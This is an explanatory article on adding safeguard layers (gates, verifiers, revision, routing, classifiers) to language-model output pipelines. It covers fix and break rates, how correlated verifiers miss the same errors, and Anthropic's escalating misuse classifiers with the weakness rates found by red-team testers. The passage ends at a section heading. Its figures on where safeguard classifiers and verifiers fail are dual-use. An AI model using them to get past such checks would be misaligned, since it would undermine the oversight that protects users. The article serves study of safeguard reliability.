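# Why failures persist and new ones appear when safeguards are added to a language model's output pipeline

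## What a safeguard layer does to an output, and the four results to count

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text that is sometimes wrong. Developers who build products on such a model often add steps after or around it to catch, block, correct or inform its output. Each of these steps is called a layer. A layer can be a filter that blocks some answers, a second model that checks the first, a search that fetches supporting documents, a round of revision, or a person who reads the result. The model whose output the layers act on is called the generator, and the generator and layers together form the output pipeline.

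A safeguard layer can reduce errors, but some usually remain and the layer can create others. A persistent failure is an output that is wrong both before and after developers add the layer. A new failure, or regression (a term from software testing), is an output that was acceptable before and is unacceptable afterwards. Reitich observes in *Correction and Corruption* (2026) that developers usually judge an added step by its net effect on the success rate. That single number doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure.

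### A pipeline for questions about heart disease

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a pipeline that answers clinical questions on the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines and then checks its own answers. The guidelines tell doctors which drug or procedure to choose and at what measured threshold.

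The generator, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, first writes an answer of six or seven sentences without looking anything up. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into individual claims. For each claim about the guidelines, the pipeline retrieves the five closest passages from a hand-checked collection of guideline text, and GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the answer to change the refuted claims. The cycle can repeat up to three times. The researchers ran 160 questions through four versions of the retrieval step, three times each, and audited by hand all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted on its first pass.

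Both kinds of failure occurred. Two answers gave the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode (a burst of fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers) as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and the error persisted because the verifier accepted both. Elsewhere, the verifier rejected claims that agreed with the guideline, and GPT-5.4, when instructed to fix them, introduced errors into some of them.

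### The kinds of layer

A gate only accepts or rejects an output. A revision layer rewrites the output or asks the model to rewrite it. The cardiology pipeline contains a revision layer, but its verifier would have been a gate if the pipeline had withheld every answer with a refuted claim.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) compares a gate and an automatic repair step on identical faults. The test used 216 counting tasks and six types of fault that can corrupt a count without raising an error. With no safeguard, 132 of the counts were wrong and 84 were right. The gate, named SilentGuard, replaced suspect counts with "unknown" but could not correct them. It withheld 79 wrong counts and 43 right ones, and let through 53 wrong counts and 41 right ones. The repair step could correct counts, and it returned 79 right ones, more than the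 gate did. But it also returned 102 wrong counts, and 49 of its repairs were wrong but marked as verified, so a user could not tell them from correct answers.

Evidence retrieval supplies documents to the generator before it writes or to a checker afterwards. It changes what the other layers can catch, though it doesn't accept or reject anything itself. When Masimov and colleagues restricted the search to the guideline and section that a question concerned, the verifier caught 47 of the 59 distinct errors a clinician had confirmed, up from 42. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes a checker that first reports whether a draft reply to a patient contains an error, then classifies the error. The checker's baseline version uses the patient's message, the draft and health record data, with no further retrieved context.

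Routing passes a request to another model. According to Anthropic, automated classifiers run on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and requests in certain fields, including a large share of questions on toxicology and drug design, fall back to one of the company's Opus models. A pharmacist's ordinary question about overdoses could therefore be routed to another model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to combine a gate with routing. A classifier blocks the request to Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. OpenAI has tested something similar for emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025) that the switch happens message by message and is temporary.

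Human review is the most expensive layer, so developers have to choose which outputs people check. Masimov and colleagues ran a second model on 300 claims that the verifier had accepted, and it rejected 11. A clinician who could not see either model's verdict found 3 of those 11 wrong, compared with 2 of 89 drawn at random from the rest. The counts are small, but the researchers' advice to review claims on which the two models disagree first is reasonable.

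A reviewer who sees the model's verdict is also a less independent check on it. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had a language model look for prescribing problems in the records of 277 patients of England's National Health Service, while a clinician graded its output. Because the model often changed its verdicts on repeated runs, the researchers expected the clinician to agree with it about 87.8% of the time, but the actual rate was 95.7%. They attribute the gap to anchoring, the tendency of reviewers to favor an answer they have already seen.

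### Failure depends on the requirement

Whether an output has failed depends on what it was required to do. The system that Normand and colleagues tested flagged all 206 patients who had a prescribing problem, so it would meet a requirement to flag every such patient, though it also needlessly flagged 12 of the 71 patients without one. If it must also name every problem correctly and propose the right remedy, its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

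Masimov and colleagues faced the same choice when they sorted their 606 flags. They found 284 claims that contradicted the guideline text and 235 that agreed with it but that the verifier had mistakenly refuted. Another 37 followed a different version of the guidelines, and 50 were correct according to an outside source, although the collection did not settle the matter. The researchers counted only the 284 as errors that the pipeline is meant to catch. A hospital that wanted medically defensible answers, whatever their source, might classify the same outputs differently and get different totals.

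A comparison must also apply the same requirement before and after the layer. Reitich gives the example of a test that first records whether an answer is correct and then whether a judge approves of it. The difference between the two scores measures the judge's accuracy, not how much the layer improved the answers.

A needless block can also be a failure. In one of the records that Normand and colleagues examined, a 56-year-old woman was taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet. The system flagged a duplicate prescription and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. But her doctor intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. A layer that acted on this flag would have turned a correct dose into a wrong one. Refusing a legitimate question is likewise a failure if the system is required to answer such questions. Anthropic says in *Why Claude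 switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it aims to block fewer legitimate requests as it continues to work on the safeguards. The 43 correct counts that SilentGuard withheld are failures if users need a count, but harmless if the only requirement is never to release a wrong one.

### The before-and-after table

Once the requirement is fixed, each output is right or wrong before the layer acts and right or wrong afterwards, so there are four possible results. For example, an assistant answers questions about medicines, and a revision layer checks each answer and rewrites those it flags. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong before revision. The layer flags 120 of the wrong answers and corrects 60 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 right answers and makes 20 of them wrong.

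| | Right after the layer | Wrong after the layer | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong before** | 60 (fixed) | 140 (persistent) | 200 |
| **Right before** | 780 (still right) | 20 (new) | 800 |
| **Total after** | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The safeguard layer reduces errors from 200 to 160. Of the 160 wrong answers that still reach users, the layer never flagged 80, flagged 60 without repairing them, and itself produced the other 20, or one in eight.

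These counts give four rates. Detection recall, the share of wrong outputs that the layer flags, is 120 of 200, or 60%. The remaining 40% is the blind-spot rate. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) likewise splits a generator's errors into those a verifier detects and those it misses. Repair success, the share of flagged wrong outputs that end up right, is 60 of 120, or 50%. The false alarm rate, the share of right outputs that the layer flags, is 40 of 800, or 5%.

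Two further rates describe the layer's whole effect. The fix rate is the share of wrong outputs that the layer makes right, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. The break rate is the share of right outputs that it makes wrong, here 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. Reitich, who calls them the correction rate and the corruption rate, shows that together they account exactly for the net change:

*fall in errors = (wrong before × fix rate) − (right before × break rate)*

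In the example this gives 200 × 0.30 − 800 × 0.025 = 60 − 20 = 40.

Very different layers could produce the same net reduction of 40 errors. A layer that flags only 40 wrong answers, repairs them all and changes nothing else leaves 160 errors, and so does one that fixes 140 answers and breaks 100. The first would need better detection and the second far more restraint, but developers can't tell from the totals which one they have. The layer in the worked example would need three separate remedies: better detection for the 80 unflagged errors, better repair for the 60 unrepaired ones, and fewer false alarms or gentler rewriting for the 20 new ones.

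Reitich also shows that, by this formula, a layer leaves the number of errors unchanged when its fix rate equals its break rate multiplied by the ratio of right to wrong outputs. That ratio is 4 when the generator is right 80% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. If the same layer, with its fix rate of 30% and break rate of 2.5%, is placed behind a better generator that makes only 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, it fixes 15 answers and breaks about 24, so errors rise from 50 to about 59. This example assumes that the layer's two rates stay the same, but in practice a better generator may change them, since its errors may be harder to find.

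### The table in real measurements

Reitich counted the four results for 500 arithmetic problems. When the model Llama 3.2 solved them again after seeing a worked solution to each from another model, Mistral, it fixed 32 wrong answers and broke 114 right ones. Its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of its answers and broke 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama still fixed about 40% of its wrong answers, so counting only fixes would hide its drop in accuracy.

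Published totals often don't show how many answers fall under each of the four results. Reitich reworked a result by Huang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 review its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. The review could have fixed nothing and broken 8 correct answers, or fixed all 9 wrong answers and broken 17 correct ones, and the totals fit both equally well.

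The same arithmetic applies when developers change a whole system. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) compares successive versions of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, and counts the cases that flip from fail to pass and from pass to fail. One candidate version fixed 42 cases, more than any other, but broke 28, for a net gain of 14. Zhang's release rule rejected it. None of the versions that the rule accepted broke more than 5 cases.

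In the cardiology pipeline, Masimov and colleagues counted 59 confirmed errors among the flagged claims after grouping repeated flags of the same claim. Of these, 38 (64%) ended cleanly corrected. The verifier also wrongly refuted 75 correct claims, and rewriting turned 15 of those into errors. Of the 49 genuine errors that the researchers traced among claims still refuted in the final answers, 17 came from correction. The audit covered only flagged claims. For unflagged claims, the researchers relied on the clinician's sample of 100 accepted claims, which put the share of wrong claims at 3.2%, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 6.7%.

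To fill in the table, developers need a copy of each output from before the layer acted. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recommend keeping a copy at every step and use a block-stacking puzzle to show why. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After an external program checked the plans and GPT-4 revised the rejected ones, 88 were valid. The final count measures how well the whole loop works and is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 plans alone. Even with complete records, developers need statistical tests before they attribute a few new failures to a layer, because some outputs will change between two runs of an unchanged system.

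Researchers disagree about how often each of the four results usually occurs. Some expect added checks to remove more errors. In *Odds Law* (2026), each check whose mistakes are independent of the generator's multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right. Others expect added checks to miss the same errors because, as Han argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), the errors that survive early checks are the ones most likely to pass later ones. Others worry that checks that rewrite outputs break good ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a break rate of 51% in one group of self-corrections, where the model's own check had often rejected correct answers. Some hold that only checks based on outside evidence repair errors reliably. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) takes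 a similar position, as does Wahi in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), who lets a mechanical test overrule a model's approval but never the reverse.

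## The case that each added check removes more errors

Safety engineers usually place several imperfect protections between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that one can stop what another lets through. They call this defense in depth. James Reason, who studied human error, compared the protections to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each slice has holes, and that harm occurs only when the holes in all the slices line up.

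Adding checks works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a medical assistant has one check that compares every dose with a table of limits, and another in which a second model compares the answer with the patient's record. The second model may catch a wrong drug at a normal dose, which the table can't detect, and the table would catch a misplaced decimal point that the model might miss.

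AI companies have widely adopted the idea. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, developers combine safeguards because every technique has limitations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a safety-trained model with filters on its input and output. Anthropic also relies on the principle for its deployed safeguards, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as a set of mechanisms that are each imperfect but together make the model very difficult to misuse.

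*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the basic arithmetic for adding layers. If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the same problem is the product of their separate miss rates. Three layers that miss 30%, 20% and 10% of wrong outputs would together miss only 0.6%. Dung and Mai compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent and harm requires all of them to fail at once, the chance of harm is one in ten billion, compared with one in a hundred for the single technique.

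### The Odds Law

Users see only the outputs that a gate accepts, so they need to know how far they can trust those outputs. In *Odds Law*, Hidayet Aksu calculates this using odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers.

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before the check. The gate accepts a share *β* of the right answers (its true-accept rate) and a share *α* of the wrong ones (its false-accept rate). Out of all answers, *pβ* are then right and accepted, and (1 − *p*)*α* are wrong and accepted. Dividing one by the other gives the new odds:

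*odds after = pβ / ((1 − p)α) = odds before × (β / α)*

The gate therefore multiplies the odds by *β*/*α*, where *β* is one minus the false alarm rate and *α* is the blind-spot rate, whatever the odds were before. The checker in the earlier medicines example flagged 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. As a gate, it would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. The odds would rise from 4 to 9.5, so about 90.5% of the accepted answers would be right, up from 80%.

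If a second gate makes its mistakes independently of the first, the same reasoning applies again to the answers that remain, and the odds grow by another factor of *β*/*α*. Han works through a case in which half the answers are right at the start and each gate accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, the numbers are:

| Gates | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
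|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 500 | 150 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 500 | 45 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 500 | 13.5 | 97.4% |
| 5 | 500 | 1.2 | 99.8% |

When each check removes 70% of the errors that reach it, a few mediocre checks in sequence can remove as many errors as one excellent check. A check adds nothing only if it accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Unlike a revision layer, a gate can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. If it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, the accepted answers are more reliable than the generator's answers as a whole, however good the generator is.

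Real gates reject some right answers, and *Odds Law* includes an example that accounts for this. The generator is right 55% of the time, and each gate accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. After five gates, 99.9% of accepted answers are right, but only about a third of the right answers get through. To make up for this, the generator tries again after each rejection. It needs between five and six attempts on average, and each attempt takes up to six model calls, one to write the answer and five to check it. Aksu estimates that a majority vote among the same generator's answers would need about 1,400 samples to be as reliable.

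Checking can be this effective because it is often easier than answering. A program can run code against its tests or recompute a sum far more reliably than a model can write the code or solve the problem. Aksu (2026), in *Maestro Order*, tested the law in a simulation, where two gates raised reliability from 55% to 98% and four raised it to 99.9%. The simulation used artificial solvers and verifiers with chosen error rates, so it confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about how real models behave.

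### Any layer may block, or two must agree

The gates so far follow one rule: any of them can reject an output. Developers can instead require a second layer to confirm the first before the system blocks anything. Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests, and Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give formulas for both rules. Applied to two independent layers that each miss 20% of wrong outputs and flag 5% of right ones, the formulas give:

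| | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 20% | 5% |
| Two layers, either may block | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two layers, both must agree | 36% | 0.25% |

If layers err independently and any one of them can block an output, their miss rates multiply, so misses become rare. False alarms accumulate, however, because a good output has to pass every layer. Five layers that each wrongly block 2% of good outputs will together block 9.6% of them (1 − 0.98⁵). If the system instead blocks an output only when two layers both flag it, the false alarm rates multiply and false alarms become rare, but the system misses every wrong output that either layer fails to flag.

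Mathematical proofs suit the stricter rule because one flaw can invalidate a proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, accepted a proof only after it passed their model-based verifier five times. With each of three leading models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when they instead picked the best of 32 attempts. The pipeline also revises proofs between checks, so repeated checking can't account for all of the improvement.

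*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures the trade-off more directly. Its method checks a whole proof, then its halves, then smaller pieces, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. The paper tests this method with the model GPT-5-mini on 1,000 solutions graded by human experts. The model caught 81.6% of flawed proofs, compared with about 66% using a single check, a figure implied by the paper's combined scores. It accepted 85.0% of correct proofs, down from 91.7% with a single check.

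Some of those apparent false alarms were correct rejections. When the researchers reviewed 20 rejected proofs that the graders had marked correct, 10 contained critical errors the graders had missed, and only 4 of the rejections were baseless. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless. A weak checker that can reject proofs can therefore do a lot of harm under this rule.

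If both layers must agree, the second check needs to run only on what the first one flags. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how public health programs test for HIV this way, using a highly sensitive test first and then a highly specific one, which can be more expensive, to confirm the positives. Böttcher and colleagues show that testing in sequence gives the same error rates as running both tests on everyone, but requires fewer tests.

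In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 50 are bad. A low-compute screen flags 95% of the bad outputs and 10% of the good ones, so it sends about 143 outputs to a stronger check. That check confirms 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly confirms 2% of the good ones. Together they block about 43 bad outputs and 2 good ones. The stronger check alone would have blocked 45 bad outputs and 19 good ones, and it would have had to run on all 1,000. Escalating only the flagged outputs therefore misses about two more bad outputs, but it wrongly blocks about 17 fewer good ones and avoids most of the computation.

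### Escalation in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has built a system of this kind to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A linear probe screens every exchange by computing a weighted sum of the numbers inside the protected model as the model writes. The model has to calculate those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

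When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the reply together with the user's request. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, to decide whether to refuse. This is less strict than requiring both layers to agree, because a very high score from one can make up for a moderate score from the other.

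The classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so the probe has to flag generously. It can do so because a flag only leads to a second check. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, refusals would have been about 110 times as common. The 0.05% includes any justified refusals, so mistaken refusals affected at most 0.05% of queries. The first generation of the system had a refusal rate of 0.38%.

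The system also needs only about one fortieth of the computation of the researchers' baseline, a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% when the system protects Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

Escalation did not reduce refusals, though. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.038% for the single classifier and 0.050% for the final system. The final system needed less computation and apparently gave better protection. Testers whom Anthropic had invited to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. The rate for the single classifier was about 0.009 per thousand, based on two discoveries. The comparison is only suggestive because the counts are so small and the two systems protected different Claude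 models.

The researchers' tests on a fixed set of about 7,000 past attack attempts support defense in depth more clearly. Combining the probe with a small external classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than combining two external classifiers, which takes more compute. The scores of the probe and the small classifier were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. The probe and the external classifier probably complement each other because the probe uses the protected model's internal activity, while the classifier reads the text.

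### The assumption of independent errors

All of this arithmetic assumes that the layers make their errors independently. If an output is wrong, one check's accepting it must not make another check more likely to accept it. The same must hold for false alarms on correct outputs. If Dung and Mai's ten techniques always failed together, the chance of harm would be 10%, the same as with one technique. *Odds Law* also states this condition, noting that a gate adds little or nothing if it only rereads evidence the earlier gates have used.

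The errors of real safeguard layers can be close to independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. The test set contained 560 actions that a safeguard should block. A layer of 174 fixed rules, which search an action's text for suspicious patterns, missed 13.4% of these actions. A language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both layers. In the test, 1.3% did, or 7 of the 560.

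This is probably the best evidence for the view that each added check removes more errors, but it has limits. The two layers missed so few of the same actions that Yang could not establish statistically that the layers were independent, only that the data showed no sign of a link. Independence also helps little if a layer is weak. The rules missed 52.9% of the 87 actions from areas they did not target, such as cloud computing, so in those areas they would let through about half of whatever the judge missed.

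The result also depended on pairing two different kinds of check. When Yang paired two language model judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions, both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

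## The case that added checks miss the same errors

Two checks of the same kind often miss the same errors, as Yang's pair of language model judges did. Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models, when some tried to make programs more reliable through N-version programming. In this method, separate programmers each write a version of the program from the same specification, a computer runs every version on each input, and the output most versions agree on counts as correct. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

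### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

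Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The published statistics imply that independent failures would have coincided on only about 126. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared angles by comparing their cosines, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of the computer's limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. These faults occurred in programs from both universities, so shared teaching probably doesn't explain them.

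About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest two possible reasons. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and testing may remove the unusual mistakes while leaving the common ones. Both ideas also appear in recent work on language models.

The experiment covered a single, fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have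 started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification.

### Errors that survive early gates

Aksu's Odds Law treats every wrong answer as equally likely to pass a gate. Han instead gives each wrong answer its own probability of passing, *α*. An obvious mistake might have an *α* of 0.1 and a subtle one 0.9.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 wrong answers, of which 750 are obvious and 250 are subtle. Each gate accepts 10% of the obvious errors that reach it and 90% of the subtle ones. The first gate accepts 75 obvious errors and 225 subtle ones, or 300 in all, so its blind-spot rate is 30%. Three quarters of the errors that reach the second gate are subtle. It accepts about 8 obvious errors and 202 subtle ones, or 70% of the 300, whereas a 30% rate would have left only 90. A third gate accepts 87% of what is left, because the share of subtle errors rises with each gate.

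Han turns this into a formula. A wrong answer with chance *α* gets past *k* gates with probability *α* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *α*ᵏ. The average of *α*ᵏ over all the wrong answers is the share of them that gets past all *k* gates. Statisticians call this average the *k*-th moment of *α*, written *m*ₖ. If the gates accept every right answer, then:

*odds after k gates = odds before / m*ₖ

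In the example, *m*₁ is 0.30, *m*₂ is 0.21 and *m*₃ is 0.183. The Odds Law would use 0.30, 0.09 and 0.027. The two agree at the first gate. After that, the Odds Law is too optimistic unless every wrong answer has the same *α*.

One number measures how far a verifier departs from independence: the correlation between two of its verdicts on the same wrong answer. It is

*correlation = (m*₂ *− m*₁²*) / (m*₁*(1 − m*₁*))*

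The correlation is 0 if the verifier is equally likely to accept every wrong answer. It is 1 if the verifier always accepts some wrong answers and always rejects the others, so a second check by it never changes the result. In the example, the correlation is 0.12/0.21, or about 0.57.

Han's main illustration uses a more moderate correlation of 0.3, with the values of *α* spread smoothly between 0 and 1. It starts from the same 500 right and 500 wrong answers as the earlier example of the Odds Law, and the first gate again accepts 30% of the wrong ones. The formula gives:

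| Gates | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, correlation 0.3 | Share of accepted answers that are right, independent errors | Share of accepted answers that are right, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 77 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 13.5 | 48 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 25 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 9 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

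After five gates, about 20 times as many wrong answers remain as the Odds Law predicts, and after ten gates about 3,000 times as many. The first gate accepts 30% of the wrong answers that reach it, the fifth accepts 74%, and the tenth accepts 86%.

Wrong answers keep falling as gates are added, but more and more slowly. If errors were independent, going from five gates to ten would reduce wrong answers about 400-fold. At a correlation of 0.3, it reduces them to a little over a third of their previous number, and each later doubling of the gates has a similar effect. Someone who extrapolated from the first gate's effect would therefore end up with far too little protection.

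The outlook is worse if the verifier never catches some errors. Suppose that 50 of the 500 wrong answers have an *α* of exactly 1. However many gates of this kind the developers add, those 50 remain alongside the 500 right answers, so at most 90.9% of the accepted answers can be right. Han calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling. It depends only on the share of answers that are right at the start and the share of wrong answers that the verifier can never catch.

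### When further gates do harm

These calculations assume that the gates accept every right answer. Real gates reject some, and right answers too can differ in how likely they are to be rejected. For example, a verifier may repeatedly reject correct but unusual code. Another gate makes the accepted answers more reliable only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones.

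In Han's example of harm, a gate accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but almost every right answer has a real chance of rejection, while a fair number of wrong answers are nearly certain to pass. The formula implies that the fifth gate still accepts slightly more of the right answers that reach it (75.0%) than of the wrong ones (74.2%), but the sixth accepts more of the wrong answers (77.7%) than of the right ones (76.5%).

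The share of accepted answers that are right therefore rises from 69.0% after one gate to 78.7% after five, but by the fifth gate only about 18% of the right answers remain. The share then falls to 75.1% after ten gates and 62.3% after twenty, whereas the Odds Law predicts that it would keep rising towards 100%.

Han intends this version of the theory for pipelines that can't write a new answer after a rejection. If the generator can try again, rejecting a correct answer mainly adds time and computation.

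Han has tested the theory only on synthetic data. In one test, Han simulated verdicts on 4,000 wrong answers with a known correlation of 0.3, estimated the correlation from eight verdicts per answer, and predicted the reliability of longer sequences. The prediction for five gates was 95.4%, and the true value was 95.3%. This confirms that the estimation method works when the theory's assumptions hold, but not that real verifiers have a correlation near 0.3. The theory also treats gates as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one verifier better than a mixture of different checks.

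### Errors that models miss in their own work

Several discussions of this problem cite a figure of 64.5% from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025). Han incorrectly describes it as the average share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking.

Tsui inserted the same error in one of two places, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The error might be the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, or a faulty step in a longer solution. Tsui then counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is the relative gap between the two rates:

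*blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in its own reply / success after the same error in the user's message)*

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error appears to be its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 openly available models was 64.5%, which is the relative drop in recovery, not the share of errors left uncorrected.

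The gap depends heavily on the model's training. It was small or even negative in reasoning models, which, unlike the 14 models, reason at length before they answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap in the 14 models by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples that rarely show someone noticing and fixing a mistake.

Tsui also tested errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result gets less attention than the 64.5% figure, but it is more relevant to adding a check by the same model, because the models still missed most of the errors even outside their own replies. Tsui can't tell whether the models lacked the knowledge to correct these missed errors or failed to use it.

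A model may also be especially likely to accept its own errors when it acts as a separate verifier. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this on questions about medical images by pairing every generator with every verifier, hiding the generator's identity, and comparing how often each verifier accepted wrong answers. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors than another model's.

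### Stronger generators make subtler errors

Errors also become harder to detect as generators improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check all 15 models' solutions. To keep the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

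On the mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Wrong solutions from weak generators often contain contradictions or other obvious mistakes. A strong generator's wrong solution is more likely to miss a case early on and stay consistent from there, so it looks much like a right one.

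When the generator was strong, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved the results little more than using Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, because both missed most of the generator's errors.

Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers reject more correct answers on harder problems. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong may reject a correct solution. On hard problems, verifiers made this kind of error in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections examined. This supports the assumption behind Han's example of harm, that some correct answers are much more likely than others to fail a check.

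*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* reports a similar effect of generator strength. The experiment used a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a more expensive model takes over when a verifier rejects the answer. The verifier was always GPT-4o-mini, while the cheap model ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are usually more capable. On school mathematics problems, the blind-spot rate rose from 12% for the smallest model to 55% for the 14-billion-parameter model. It then levelled off, as the differences among the three largest models were within the margin of error.

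The number of errors that reach users depends on how often the generator makes mistakes and what share of them the verifier misses. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, so users won't necessarily see more errors even if the verifier misses a larger share. But developers can't measure that share once and assume it will hold after they upgrade the generator.

The same study then kept a 7-billion-parameter model as the generator and changed the verifier, this time on harder mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. GPT-4.1 also sent 92 of the 200 queries (46%) to the expensive model, although only 39% of the answers were wrong. About 74 of those escalations were for wrong answers and about 18 were for right ones. The better verifier removed most of the blind spot, but the pipeline paid for the expensive model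 on nearly half of all queries, an expense that a cascade is meant to avoid.

These results support part of Han's theory by showing that some errors are much harder to detect than others, but they do not establish that different verifiers miss the same errors. A verifier can have a high blind-spot rate because the generator's errors are subtle, because it shares the generator's misconceptions, or because it accepts almost everything. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* attributes its result to subtler errors, since the verifier stayed the same while the generator improved.

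### Nine judges with about two independent votes

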